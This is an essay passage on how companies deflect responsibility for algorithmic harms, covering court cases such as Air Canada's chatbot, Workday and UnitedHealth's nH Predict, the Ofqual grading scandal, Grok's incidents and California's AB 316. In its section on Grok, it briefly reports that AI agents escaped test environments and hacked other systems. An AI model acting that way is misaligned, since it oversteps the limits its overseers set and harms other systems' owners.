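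The owner also made most of the important decisions. It chose the system's goal and data, how much testing was enough, when to release the system and whether to keep it running after complaints. In Pasquale's story about Alice, the lender, not any of its models, decided that one bad prediction was enough to refuse her.

Kirsten Martin, a scholar of business ethics, applies the same reasoning to complexity. In *Ethical Implications and Accountability of Algorithms* (2019), she argues that a firm that designs an algorithm also determines how much responsibility people can take for the decision. If it builds a system that nobody can question or override, it takes on responsibility for the results. Like Cofone and Strandburg, she concludes that an inscrutable model is no excuse, because the firm chose it. She points out that firms could otherwise escape accountability by making their systems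 more complicated.

Her argument is less decisive where no simpler model can do the job. A hospital that chooses an opaque cancer detector because it saves more lives is still responsible for that choice, but it has a good justification and so is not necessarily to blame for it.

Owners are usually right that nobody intended the harm. This matters little in a negligence case, which is about carelessness, but it can matter a great deal where liability depends on the defendant's state of mind. In July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to continue a defamation case against Google over its former chatbot Bard, according to Claims Journal (2026). Bard had allegedly spread false accusations of sexual assault against him. If the courts treat Starbuck as a public figure, he will have to prove under American law that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly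 disregarded the truth. It is not obvious whose knowledge counts when a model generated the statements.

People who claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm often confuse predicting a particular event with predicting a kind of event. A lender knows that it will wrongly refuse some good customers, even if it can't predict which ones. The maker of a cancer detector can measure the rate of false alarms before selling it, without knowing which patients will get them.

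What an owner foresees also depends on what it checks. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), another analysis of the state's bill, describes a hypothetical company that sells navigation software for driverless cars. To save money, the company skips recommended safety checks and never properly tests how the software handles construction zones. A car meets an unmarked road closure, accelerates and hits a pedestrian. The company could honestly say that it didn't expect the accident, but closed roads are common, and it didn't foresee the danger because it had skimped on testing.

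Foreseeability is harder to judge when a person acts between the system and the harm. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company says it could not have known what the gunman planned. That may well be true, but any company with hundreds of millions of users can expect a few of them to be planning violence. The court would have to decide what precautions that general knowledge requires.

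### Careful owners and rogue employees

Sometimes a system does harm even though its owner took every reasonable precaution. Suppose a hospital thoroughly tests and monitors a diagnostic model, which then fails in a way no specialist had seen before. The hospital wasn't negligent, and software can't be negligent in the way a doctor can, so a patient who sues for negligence gets nothing.

The legal scholars Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner think present law leaves gaps of this kind, and that the gaps will widen as companies delegate more decisions to software. In *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they propose a different rule for each of three situations. If a company uses an algorithm as it would use an agent, the company should be liable for the algorithm's failures. If people and algorithms work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions,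 the enterprise as a whole should be liable. If many systems interact and nobody can identify which one caused the harm, the industry should pay into a fund for the victims.

So even two of the strongest defenders of the idea of a gap don't accept that victims should bear the loss when nobody is to blame. Cooper and colleagues likewise separate accountability, which means coming forward to answer for a harm, from liability, which means compensating the victim. They recommend strict liability for the firms best placed to prevent certain harms, so that those firms would pay whether or not they were careless.

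The law already treats employers somewhat like this. An employer usually has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. Two cases against the British supermarket chain Morrisons tested the limits of this rule. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court held the company liable for a petrol station attendant's assault on a customer, although it hadn't wanted him to do it. In 2020 the court held that Morrisons was not liable for an internal auditor who had put the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online, because he was pursuing a grudge against the company rather than doing its business.

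An owner that calls its algorithm "rogue" is in effect comparing it to the auditor. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) raises the question of whether owners of "rogue AI" will argue that it acted outside the scope of its duties. The comparison fails for most systems. A credit model that wrongly rejects an applicant has no grudge and is doing the job its owner gave it. An AI agent that leaves its assigned task and breaks into another company's computers would be a closer match, though its owner would still have decided what it could access.

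However, the comparison with employees has a weakness that helps owners. An employer is liable only if a court first finds that the employee did something wrong, and courts have no settled way to decide whether software behaved carelessly. Beckers and Teubner would have the law treat some algorithms as agents for this limited purpose and make the owner liable for their failures.

### Air Canada's chatbot

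In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within a week. Air Canada refused the refund, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

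Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), records the airline's argument that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". Air Canada didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

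The famous phrase about a separate legal entity is therefore Rivers's, though a BBC article quoted by California's Senate Judiciary Committee attributes it to the airline. Air Canada may have meant only that no agent, servant or representative could change the terms of a ticket, as airline contracts often say. The airline also relied on its contract, but it never gave Rivers a copy. The best-known example of the rogue algorithm defence could therefore be Rivers's reading of a badly argued small claim, which makes it poor evidence that companies often make this argument in court.

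Rivers was still right about responsibility. Air Canada had written the policy and published the page that contradicted the chatbot. It could have found the mistake by asking the chatbot an obvious question. The airline argued that Moffatt should have checked the linked page, but Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another.

### The "mutant algorithm"

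In March 2020 the British education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the pandemic. The Department for Education's *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier* told the head of Ofqual, the exams regulator, to standardise teachers' assessments across schools and to ensure, as far as possible, that the distribution of grades followed "a similar profile to that in previous years". Ofqual (2020) replied on April 15, noting the instruction and opening a consultation on how to carry it out.

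For most subjects, Ofqual had schools rank their pupils and then fitted the ranking to the school's past results, adjusting for the current pupils' earlier exam results. A brilliant pupil at a school that seldom got top grades was therefore unlikely to get one. Ofqual relied more on teachers' grades for classes too small for reliable statistics, which tended to favour private schools. When the results of A-levels, the school-leaving exams, came out in August, about 40% of grades were lower than teachers had proposed. After several days of protest, the government accepted the teachers' grades.

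On August 26 2020 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, told pupils in Leicestershire that their grades had been "almost derailed by a mutant algorithm" (Tes, *PM blames grading crisis on 'mutant algorithm'*, 2020). But the algorithm had done what the government asked. Schools Week's *Boris Johnson claims exams fiasco has been 'sorted out'* noted that its design followed government instructions. It kept national results roughly in line with earlier years by tying individual pupils to their schools' records.

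Ministers had been warned about the algorithm, according to Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor. He told MPs that the regulator had first advised holding exams with social distancing. *'Worst-case scenario'* (Tidman, 2020) reports him as saying that the government went ahead even though Ofqual had called the algorithm the worst case.

Ofqual accounted for its actions somewhat better than Johnson did, but imperfectly. When the chair of the House of Commons Education Committee summed up Ofqual's statement as "Not me, guv", Taylor replied that Ofqual accepted its "share of responsibility" and that the fundamental mistake was to believe the public would ever accept such grades. Research Live's *Using statistical models for exam results 'impossible task', says Ofqual chair* quotes a written statement in which he said a "better" algorithm would not have made the outcome much more acceptable.

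This rightly directs attention to the decision to use an algorithm at all, though it also puts most of the blame on ministers. Williamson decided to cancel exams and set the objective, but Ofqual chose the method, including the treatment of small classes. Publishing the method didn't prevent the failure, since Ofqual released its technical report of more than 300 pages on results day, too late for anybody to use it to change the grades. Sally Collier, the head of Ofqual, resigned, as BBC News' *Ofqual warned grades system would not win public support* recalls, while Williamson kept his post for another year.

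### How xAI explained Grok

xAI's explanations for its chatbot Grok have changed from one incident to the next. In May 2025 Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X, Elon Musk's social network. xAI said that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before it reads a user's message. The company admitted that the change had bypassed its review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks on employees' changes and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

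In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said it had been "too compliant to user prompts". A few days later xAI apologised and blamed an update to code that fed instructions to the chatbot, which it said was independent of the underlying language model. The update was active for 16 hours, and its instructions included not being afraid to offend politically correct people and matching the tone of the post Grok was answering. Grok had therefore imitated extremist posts by X users.

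xAI's technical account was unusually good. Most companies would not have published the instructions that caused the trouble, and anyone who read them could see roughly how they had led to the result. But xAI did not explain why somebody at the company had wanted the instructions, or why nobody had first tested them on a few extremist posts, and this is the explanation that matters under Rubel and colleagues' test.

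Around the start of 2026, users of X had Grok edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in sexualised poses or little clothing. In January Musk said that Grok produced images only at users' request, and that when "adversarial hacking" of its prompts did something unexpected, the company fixed the bug immediately. X threatened to punish users who asked for illegal images. Users were responsible for their requests, but much of what they did required only a request in ordinary words, not hacking. xAI had also been warned about the risk after it released an image generator with a "spicy" mode in August 2025, when journalists quickly reported that it produced nude images of a celebrity. The company controlled what Grok would draw, as it showed in January by restricting who could use the feature and what it would do to pictures of real people.

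Across these episodes, xAI blamed an employee, some code and the users, and did not rely mainly on the claim that Grok had a will of its own. All three had contributed. Such explanations are harder to answer than that claim because they can be true and still leave out what the owner decided.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems, Reuters reported in December. Disclosing the incidents was a start, but the companies also have to account for how they contained and tested the agents. The European Commission had reportedly asked them about this by October.

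### California's ban

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars the "rogue algorithm" defence in court. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed a plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still present any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and show that other people were at fault.

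The legislature added the list of surviving defences in September 2025. Two industry groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had worried that courts might read the original bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. TechNet also said the bill risked creating strict liability. That was an exaggeration even before the amendment, since a plaintiff suing for negligence must still prove a duty of care, a failure to meet it, causation and damage.

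Under the law, the company in the California Assembly's driverless car example, which skipped its safety tests, can no longer argue that the software's "decision" to accelerate was an independent event that relieves it of liability. But if the company had done every test that a reasonable company would do, and the software had then failed in some new way, it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the failure, and it might win. According to the Assembly's analysis, the bill is meant to rule out the argument that an AI acted unforeseeably. The enacted text doesn't quite do that, because it lets defendants present evidence on foreseeability.

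A better objection than TechNet's is that the law changes little. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection itself called the defence "theoretical", found no sign that anyone had used it in California and doubted that it would work. *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*, by the law firm Baker Botts, agrees that the law spells out what courts would probably have decided anyway. Companies facing claims over AI can still use the arguments that, according to the California Assembly, they have relied on instead: the First Amendment, the plaintiff's failure to prove negligence, and Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post.

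Supporters of the bill answered that it was worth settling the question before anyone had to litigate it. The Children's Advocacy Institute, a co-sponsor based at the University of San Diego, said that courts had taken 25 years to decide that Amazon's marketplace was subject to the same product liability rules as a corner shop. In its letter to the governor, the institute described the Canadian case and some developers' claims that AI has something like a right to free speech as early signs of arguments to come (University of San Diego, 2025). The rule places almost no burden on honest defendants, so it can be justified without a long list of past abuses.

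The law may matter most to companies that buy AI rather than build it. Baker Botts notes that a deployer can't defend itself by saying the AI acted on its own, even if the deployer had little insight into how the model worked. Companies will instead have to rely on records of testing, monitoring and human oversight to show that they took reasonable care. A plaintiff trying to show otherwise will need the same records, which the company may claim are trade secrets.

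No court seems to have applied the ban by early December 2026. It could come up in San Francisco, where a state court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February, according to the National Law Review. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI released it without adequate safety testing. But much of the harm they describe probably happened before 2026, so the court might first have to decide whether the new law covers it.

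## How responsibility is passed to employees, customers and other firms

An owner that calls its algorithm rogue is claiming that the system acted and no person did. Owners also claim the opposite, that the algorithm only advised and a person decided. SCHUFA told OQ that its business partners made the decisions. The American health insurer UnitedHealth says that doctors on its own staff make the decisions, rather than a program that predicts how long patients will need nursing care.

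The claim that a person made the decision is sometimes true. A radiologist who studies a scan before looking at the software's result, and often disagrees with it, is clearly making the decision. But a signature alone is weak evidence that the signer decided. She also needs the information and time to disagree with the algorithm, and must be able to do so without risking her job. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, had used a program to reject more than 300,000 payment claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the program dealt with common, inexpensive procedures, but 1.2 seconds is still too short to read a patient's file.

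### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes automated systems in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure she could barely control. The term refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to shield the people inside from the full force, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. Two workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened and jammed, so coolant drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in one crucial tank. The operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and turned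 off the emergency pumps.

Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline. A presidential commission later recommended better control rooms, but still wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Plant managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble but had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

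Elish criticizes the public account for focusing on the people with the least control and leaving out those who had designed the control room or put off the repair. She doesn't claim that the operators did nothing wrong, since they did turn off the pumps.

Responsibility can also pass to an employee whose job is to watch a machine. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel and was supposed to take over in an emergency. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They also found that Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and that the company had recently cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

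The driver was at fault, but Uber had given her a job that people do badly, because it is hard to keep watching a system that nearly always works. A company that puts a person in this position gains a safety measure of uncertain value and somebody to blame if it fails. Elish says such a moral crumple zone can arise accidentally, whereas agency laundering requires the owner to present its system in a way that obscures its own role.

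### Contracts, terms of use and consent

Firms also pass responsibility to one another. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, notes that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, negotiates indemnity provisions with its more than 10,000 business customers. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, such as those from a lawsuit. Chang sees nothing wrong with this, arguing that the law should make the firm that really decides liable and that the firms can then bargain over who pays.

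Passing liability on by contract works well only if the firm that pays can also fix the problem. Suppose a flaw in a vendor's model will cause $5 million in claims, spread evenly over 10,000 customers who have promised to cover them. The vendor could repair the model for $1 million but would save nothing by doing so. Each customer would save $500 if the model were repaired, but has no access to it. So the flaw stays, although repairing it would leave the firms together $4 million better off. If the contracts left the claims with the vendor, it would make the repair.

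A contract of this kind doesn't bind the job applicant, who never signed it, so she can still sue any firm that the law makes liable to her. The vendor and the employer can use it only to decide which of them reimburses the other.

Firms pass responsibility to customers through their terms of use. OpenAI, for example, tells people in its terms to check ChatGPT's answers before relying on them. When a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation in *Walters v. OpenAI*. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had given warnings and the journalist had realised within about an hour and a half that the statement was false. Chang thinks the journalist remained the decision-maker, since he chose the question and judged the answer.

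Walters had not agreed to OpenAI's terms, yet he lost partly because of them. This makes some sense in a defamation case, because a false statement does little damage to a reputation if its only reader doesn't believe it. The reasoning doesn't apply to credit scores. If SCHUFA had warned a lender that its scores could be wrong, and the lender had refused OQ anyway, the warning would not have helped her.

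Consent notices pass responsibility to the person the decision is about. European data protection law generally forbids fully automated important decisions, but it makes an exception when the person explicitly consents. The law also requires that consent be freely given, which is doubtful when someone needs a job or a flat. The notices also leave individuals to work out what they are agreeing to.

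### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. He was rejected every time, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. One man's rejections can't show that the software is biased, but their speed suggests that in many cases no recruiter had read his application.

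Federal law on employment discrimination applies to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. Workday denied being an employer or an agent, but in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed part of the case to continue. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she found it plausible that Workday was an agent, because its customers had delegated to it their usual task of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. By contrast, she said, the maker of a spreadsheet would not be liable if an employer used it to filter out everyone over forty.

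Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The surviving claims concern disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. These claims don't require intent, so Workday can't defeat them just by showing that it meant no harm.

The harder cases involve software that only makes recommendations, such as some features of HiredScore, which Workday acquired in 2024. Chang would ask what recruiters do with the recommendations. If recruiters can reject them but almost never do, the vendor has in effect made the decision. The CJEU took a similar approach in SCHUFA, asking whether the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

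Under either rule, a vendor's liability could depend on how often people override its software, and the vendor and its customers hold the records of those overrides. A low override rate could mean that recruiters defer to the software, or that they agree with it because it is good. Checking whether they open the applications it ranks near the bottom would help distinguish the two. An employer could also insert a few deliberately bad recommendations to see whether anyone notices.

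A weakness in Chang's theory is that an agent normally acts under the control of the person it works for, but employers can't see how Workday's software ranks people. Chang answers that they can still end the contract, turn features off, audit the results and override individual decisions. But almost any customer can end a contract with a supplier, so that power doesn't distinguish an agent from an ordinary vendor. Chang's stronger argument is that the employer handed over a decision it used to make. The employer can still be liable after doing so, because the law can hold an employer and its agent liable for the same discrimination.

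Chang also says that Lin, California's civil rights regulators and Mobley's lawyers reached the same view independently, and calls this strong evidence. They were hardly independent, since the regulators finished their rule after Lin's order and the lawyers' current complaint dates from March 2026.

The case grew in May 2025, when Lin gave preliminary approval for a nationwide collective action on age discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* explains that other applicants can opt in, though Workday can contest the grouping later. Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. In January 2026 the company argued that the age discrimination statute protects employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken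 that view, but Lin rejected it.

*California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (People of Color in Tech, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Lin also let claims under California law continue, over Workday's objection that the law didn't cover applicants outside the state. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. Lin's ruling on agency concerned Mobley's allegations, so Workday can still dispute it once both sides have presented evidence.

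### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

UnitedHealth can't easily blame a vendor for the prediction program nH Predict, because it has owned naviHealth, the company behind the program, since 2020. The dispute is about Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public health insurance that mainly covers older Americans. Gene Lokken, who had one of these plans, went to hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle and later received physical therapy. UnitedHealth then stopped covering his care, and appeals on his behalf failed.

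In November 2023 his estate and that of another patient sued. The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth used a model it knew had a 90% error rate to override the judgement of patients' own doctors, and that it counted on only about 0.2% of policyholders appealing.

InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes an investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported that managers had set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a 20-day stay, that is less than five hours. Even as an average over many patients, the goal would leave employees little room to disagree with the algorithm. They would be in the moral crumple zone, because the company could say that they made the decisions while judging their work by how closely they followed the algorithm.

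UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict algorithm decides anything. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve care but not refuse it. They send doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, all doctors, who decide each case individually under Medicare's criteria and without relying on nH Predict. The algorithm estimates how long a patient will stay and what help she will need afterwards, so that coordinators can plan her discharge.

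The memorandum adds that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs to stay. These dates matter because an insurer is unlikely to end coverage on a day when nobody is reviewing the case. If the program predicts a stay of 17 days and the coordinator schedules a review for day 17, a doctor may end coverage then without ever seeing the prediction. The program could therefore increase the number of refusals even if UnitedHealth's account of how its doctors decide is entirely true. UnitedHealth says that coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgement, and Medicare requires regular assessments anyway, so the size of any effect is unknown.

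In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the contract's implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had stated in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court therefore has to decide only whether UnitedHealth kept that promise, not whether Lokken needed more care. An insurer that had made no such promise might have had the whole suit dismissed.

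The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, settled much of what UnitedHealth must disclose to the plaintiffs. It has to hand over documents about:

- how nH Predict works, and whether the company designed it to take over doctors' decisions;
- the savings that the company expected from buying naviHealth;
- the performance reviews and pay of care coordinators and medical directors;
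- the work of its internal AI review board.

The company can keep secret the source code, data, rules and medical guidelines behind the program. This division is sensible because source code can't show whether a nurse would lose her bonus for disagreeing with a prediction. The court also ordered documents from as early as 2017 so the plaintiffs can compare the company's practices before and after it began using nH Predict in 2019.

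The order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it started using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is a good reason to investigate but weak evidence about the algorithm, because the Senate's figures concern requests for advance approval, while the lawsuit is largely about patients already in a nursing facility. The company also changed its procedures and staff when it brought in naviHealth.

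In the most recent ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) of September 1 allowed UnitedHealth to add the filed-rate doctrine as a defence and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to name their experts. The doctrine generally stops customers from challenging in court a price that a regulator has approved. It matters here because the plaintiffs calculate their losses from the claim that people overpaid for insurance that promised a review by doctors (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026). UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed three days after the ruling, denies the allegations and notes that the court has not approved the case as a class action. Nobody has yet ruled on whether nH Predict replaced the doctors.

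### What a 90% reversal rate can tell us

As BenefitsPRO (2023) explains, the complaint infers its best-known number, the 90% error rate, from appeals rather than from a test of the algorithm. About 90% of patients who take a refusal to a federal administrative law judge win.

Appeals alone give an insurer little financial reason to avoid bad denials. Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials, patients appeal 1% of them, and 90% of those appeals succeed. The insurer has to reverse 90 denials, and the other 9,910 stand. If each denial saves it $5,000, the ones that stand save nearly $50 million. Losing all 100 appeals would cost it only $50,000 more than losing 90. The insurer may still face penalties from regulators, lawsuits or a loss of customers over bad denials.

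Patients may appeal more often than the complaint alleges. The health policy organisation KFF found that in 2023 people appealed about 12% of Medicare Advantage insurers' refusals to approve care in advance, and won about 82% of those appeals. Even at those rates, roughly 9,000 of the 10,000 denials would stand.

But a 90% reversal rate doesn't mean 90% of all denials were wrong, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Assuming judges always decide correctly, the two invented insurers in this table have the same record on appeal.

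| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Wrong denials that patients appeal | 90 | 90 |
| Correct denials | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct denials that patients appeal | 10 | 10 |
| Appeals that succeed | 90% | 90% |
| Denials that were wrong | 10% | 90% |

Insurer A's patients appeal mainly when they have a good case, while insurer B's patients appeal at the same rate whether or not their case is good. The appeals alone show only that at least 90 of the 10,000 denials were wrong and at least 10 were right, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.9% to 99.9%.

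People who reach an administrative law judge have usually lost at least one earlier appeal and kept going, which suggests that their cases are unusually strong. But the sickest patients may be unable to appeal at all, so some of the worst mistakes may never reach a judge. To estimate the error rate, independent doctors would have to review a random sample of denials, including ones that nobody appealed. With 400 cases, they could estimate it to within about five percentage points. This would measure the error rate of UnitedHealth's decisions. To blame nH Predict for the errors, the plaintiffs would also have to show that the program influenced those decisions.

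### Does shifting the blame work?

In eight experiments for *When Algorithms Fail* (2021), Raji Srinivasan and Gülen Sarial-Abi had people read about a brand whose mistake had hurt customers. Participants responded less negatively to the brand if an algorithm had made the mistake than if a person had, apparently because they saw the algorithm as having less of a mind and therefore less responsibility. This difference shrank or disappeared when the algorithm seemed human, used machine learning, or did a subjective or interactive task. A modern chatbot meets most of those conditions, so its owner would probably get little leniency.

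Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi also found that people were more forgiving when other technology had supervised the algorithm than when humans had. They advised companies not to publicise human supervision after a failure, though they accepted that such supervision might be what fixes the problem. This advice is reasonable for protecting a brand, but following it would hide information the public needs to decide who was responsible.

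*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023), by Yochanan Bigman and his co-authors, reports eight studies with more than 3,900 participants in the United States, Canada and Norway. Participants read about companies whose hiring disadvantaged women. They were less outraged when an algorithm was responsible than when a person was, and less inclined to hold the company legally liable. A group of Norwegian technology workers reacted the same way, so knowing more about computers doesn't seem to remove the effect.

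The participants were less outraged because they thought an algorithm was less likely to be prejudiced. That belief is reasonable, but liability for disparate impact doesn't depend on motive, so a juror who reasoned the same way could let a company off for the wrong reason.

MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) describes research on how people judge someone who makes a biased decision after getting advice from an AI system, in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare. Participants held the decision-maker less responsible if an AI had advised her, even though they expected algorithms to be less accurate in these fields. But advice from another person reduced the responsibility they assigned her by about as much. Using an algorithm may therefore protect a decision-maker from blame no better than hiring a consultant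 would, though an algorithm costs less and cannot be called as a witness.

Other experiments found that blame shifts towards companies. Ryan McManus, Catherine Mesick and Abraham Rutchick, in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (2025), compared ordinary drivers with users of self-driving cars, and ordinary soldiers with those who had handed their duties to robots. The less involved the drivers and soldiers were in the harm, the less participants blamed them and the more they blamed manufacturers and technology executives. The pattern held whether participants rated each party separately or divided a fixed amount of blame among them.

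This is encouraging because it suggests people can trace responsibility back to a company when someone explains who controlled what. Reports of real accidents are seldom that clear, as Three Mile Island showed.

Studies disagree about whether people blame the human or the automation more when the two share control. Edmond Awad and his co-authors found in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020) that people blamed the driver more, which is close to Elish's prediction. But Peng Liu and Yong Du (2022) found that people blamed automation that caused a crash more than a human driver who caused one. The difference may come from the scenarios, since Awad's main result concerns crashes in which both the driver and the car had failed.

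The kind of harm may matter too. César Hidalgo and his co-authors tested dozens of scenarios for *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021) and found that people tended to judge machines more harshly than humans for physical accidents, and humans more harshly for unfairness. This would fit both Liu and Du's findings on crashes and Bigman's on hiring decisions.

This evidence comes mainly from people reading short, invented stories and rating their reactions. A reliable difference on a rating scale can be too small to matter to a company. The larger projects repeated their main results in several scenarios, but the same researchers ran the repeats. Real cases also involve lawyers and persistent journalists.

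If Bigman's results apply outside the laboratory, UnitedHealth would face less outrage for saying that an algorithm made a mistake than for its chosen defence, that its doctors refused the care. But UnitedHealth promised in its plan documents that clinical staff and doctors would decide, so blaming the algorithm could amount to admitting a breach of contract.

### Blame as evidence

Scholars often treat blaming an algorithm as a mistake that protects the people behind it. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, agree that an AI system can't be morally responsible, but think institutions should study the blame because it can reveal what failed. They distinguish three kinds of complaint. People who say they don't understand how a system reached its result may be pointing to a lack of transparency. People who say it overruled them, or that they couldn't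 intervene, may be pointing to a loss of human control. People who say a system should never have been allowed to do something are pointing to a broken moral rule, which a technical repair may not fix.

This could be useful in the UnitedHealth case. A family might blame nH Predict because they can't understand why coverage ended, in which case they need an explanation. A nurse might also blame it, saying she had to follow its prediction, but she needs a different performance target. An investigator who dismissed both complaints as scapegoating would miss that they call for different remedies.

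Blame is an unreliable signal of harm, though. If people are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, as the experiments suggest, an institution that waits for outrage will overlook some algorithmic discrimination. It will also miss harms that nobody notices, such as when a woman is never shown a job advertisement.

The public can also assign blame based on a mistaken idea of what happened. Killoran and Park themselves write that doctors had approved the care "but nH Predict denied it", which UnitedHealth disputes and the court has yet to decide. Complaints can help an investigator decide where to look, but only records of the kind the Minnesota court has ordered can establish who made the decision.

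## How disclosure can serve the company that discloses

UnitedHealth is handing over records because a court ordered it to. A company that discloses voluntarily can choose the material, the timing and the audience, and we should expect it to choose what suits it. Even disclosure required by law can help the company, because it can then say it has nothing to hide, while people who learn how it scored them may still have no way to change the result.

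### Seeing without the power to act

Mike Ananny, who studies communication, and Kate Crawford, who studies the politics of AI, list ten limits of transparency in *Seeing without knowing* (2018). Some are technical (a model that keeps learning, for instance, will soon differ from the one its owner described), and others concern power.

Disclosure can shame a company into behaving better only if exposure can hurt it. Ananny and Crawford give the example of the data broker industry, which has survived years of calls for openness, partly because it is often impossible to trace a fact about a person back to whoever first collected it. SCHUFA is also protected from such pressure, because people in Germany can hardly avoid it, whatever they think of its formula.

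A company can also hide things by disclosing too much, which Pasquale calls obfuscation. Ananny and Crawford add that a large disclosure can bury important facts by accident, so it can be hard to tell obfuscation from honest disclosure. But a regulator can ask for searchable files, and a company that sends boxes of paper anyway is probably making the facts hard to find on purpose.

Transparency also leaves much of the work to individuals, which was Dewandre's complaint too. If nobody does it, the company can treat their silence as approval.

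Ananny and Crawford conclude that looking inside a system can't by itself make anyone accountable. They would rather examine how code, staff, users and institutions work together, which is sensible but hard to turn into a rule. Their list shows ways that disclosure can fail, but not how often it does.

### A right to an explanation

*Slave to the Algorithm?* (Edwards and Veale, 2017) compares the right to an explanation with online consent. Websites ask people to agree to the use of their data, and most people tick the box without reading anything because they cannot negotiate. The company then has a legal basis for what it wanted to do anyway. Edwards and Veale fear a similar "transparency fallacy", in which people receive explanations but lack the time, money or expertise to use them. They call this "an illusion of remedy" in a later article, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018).

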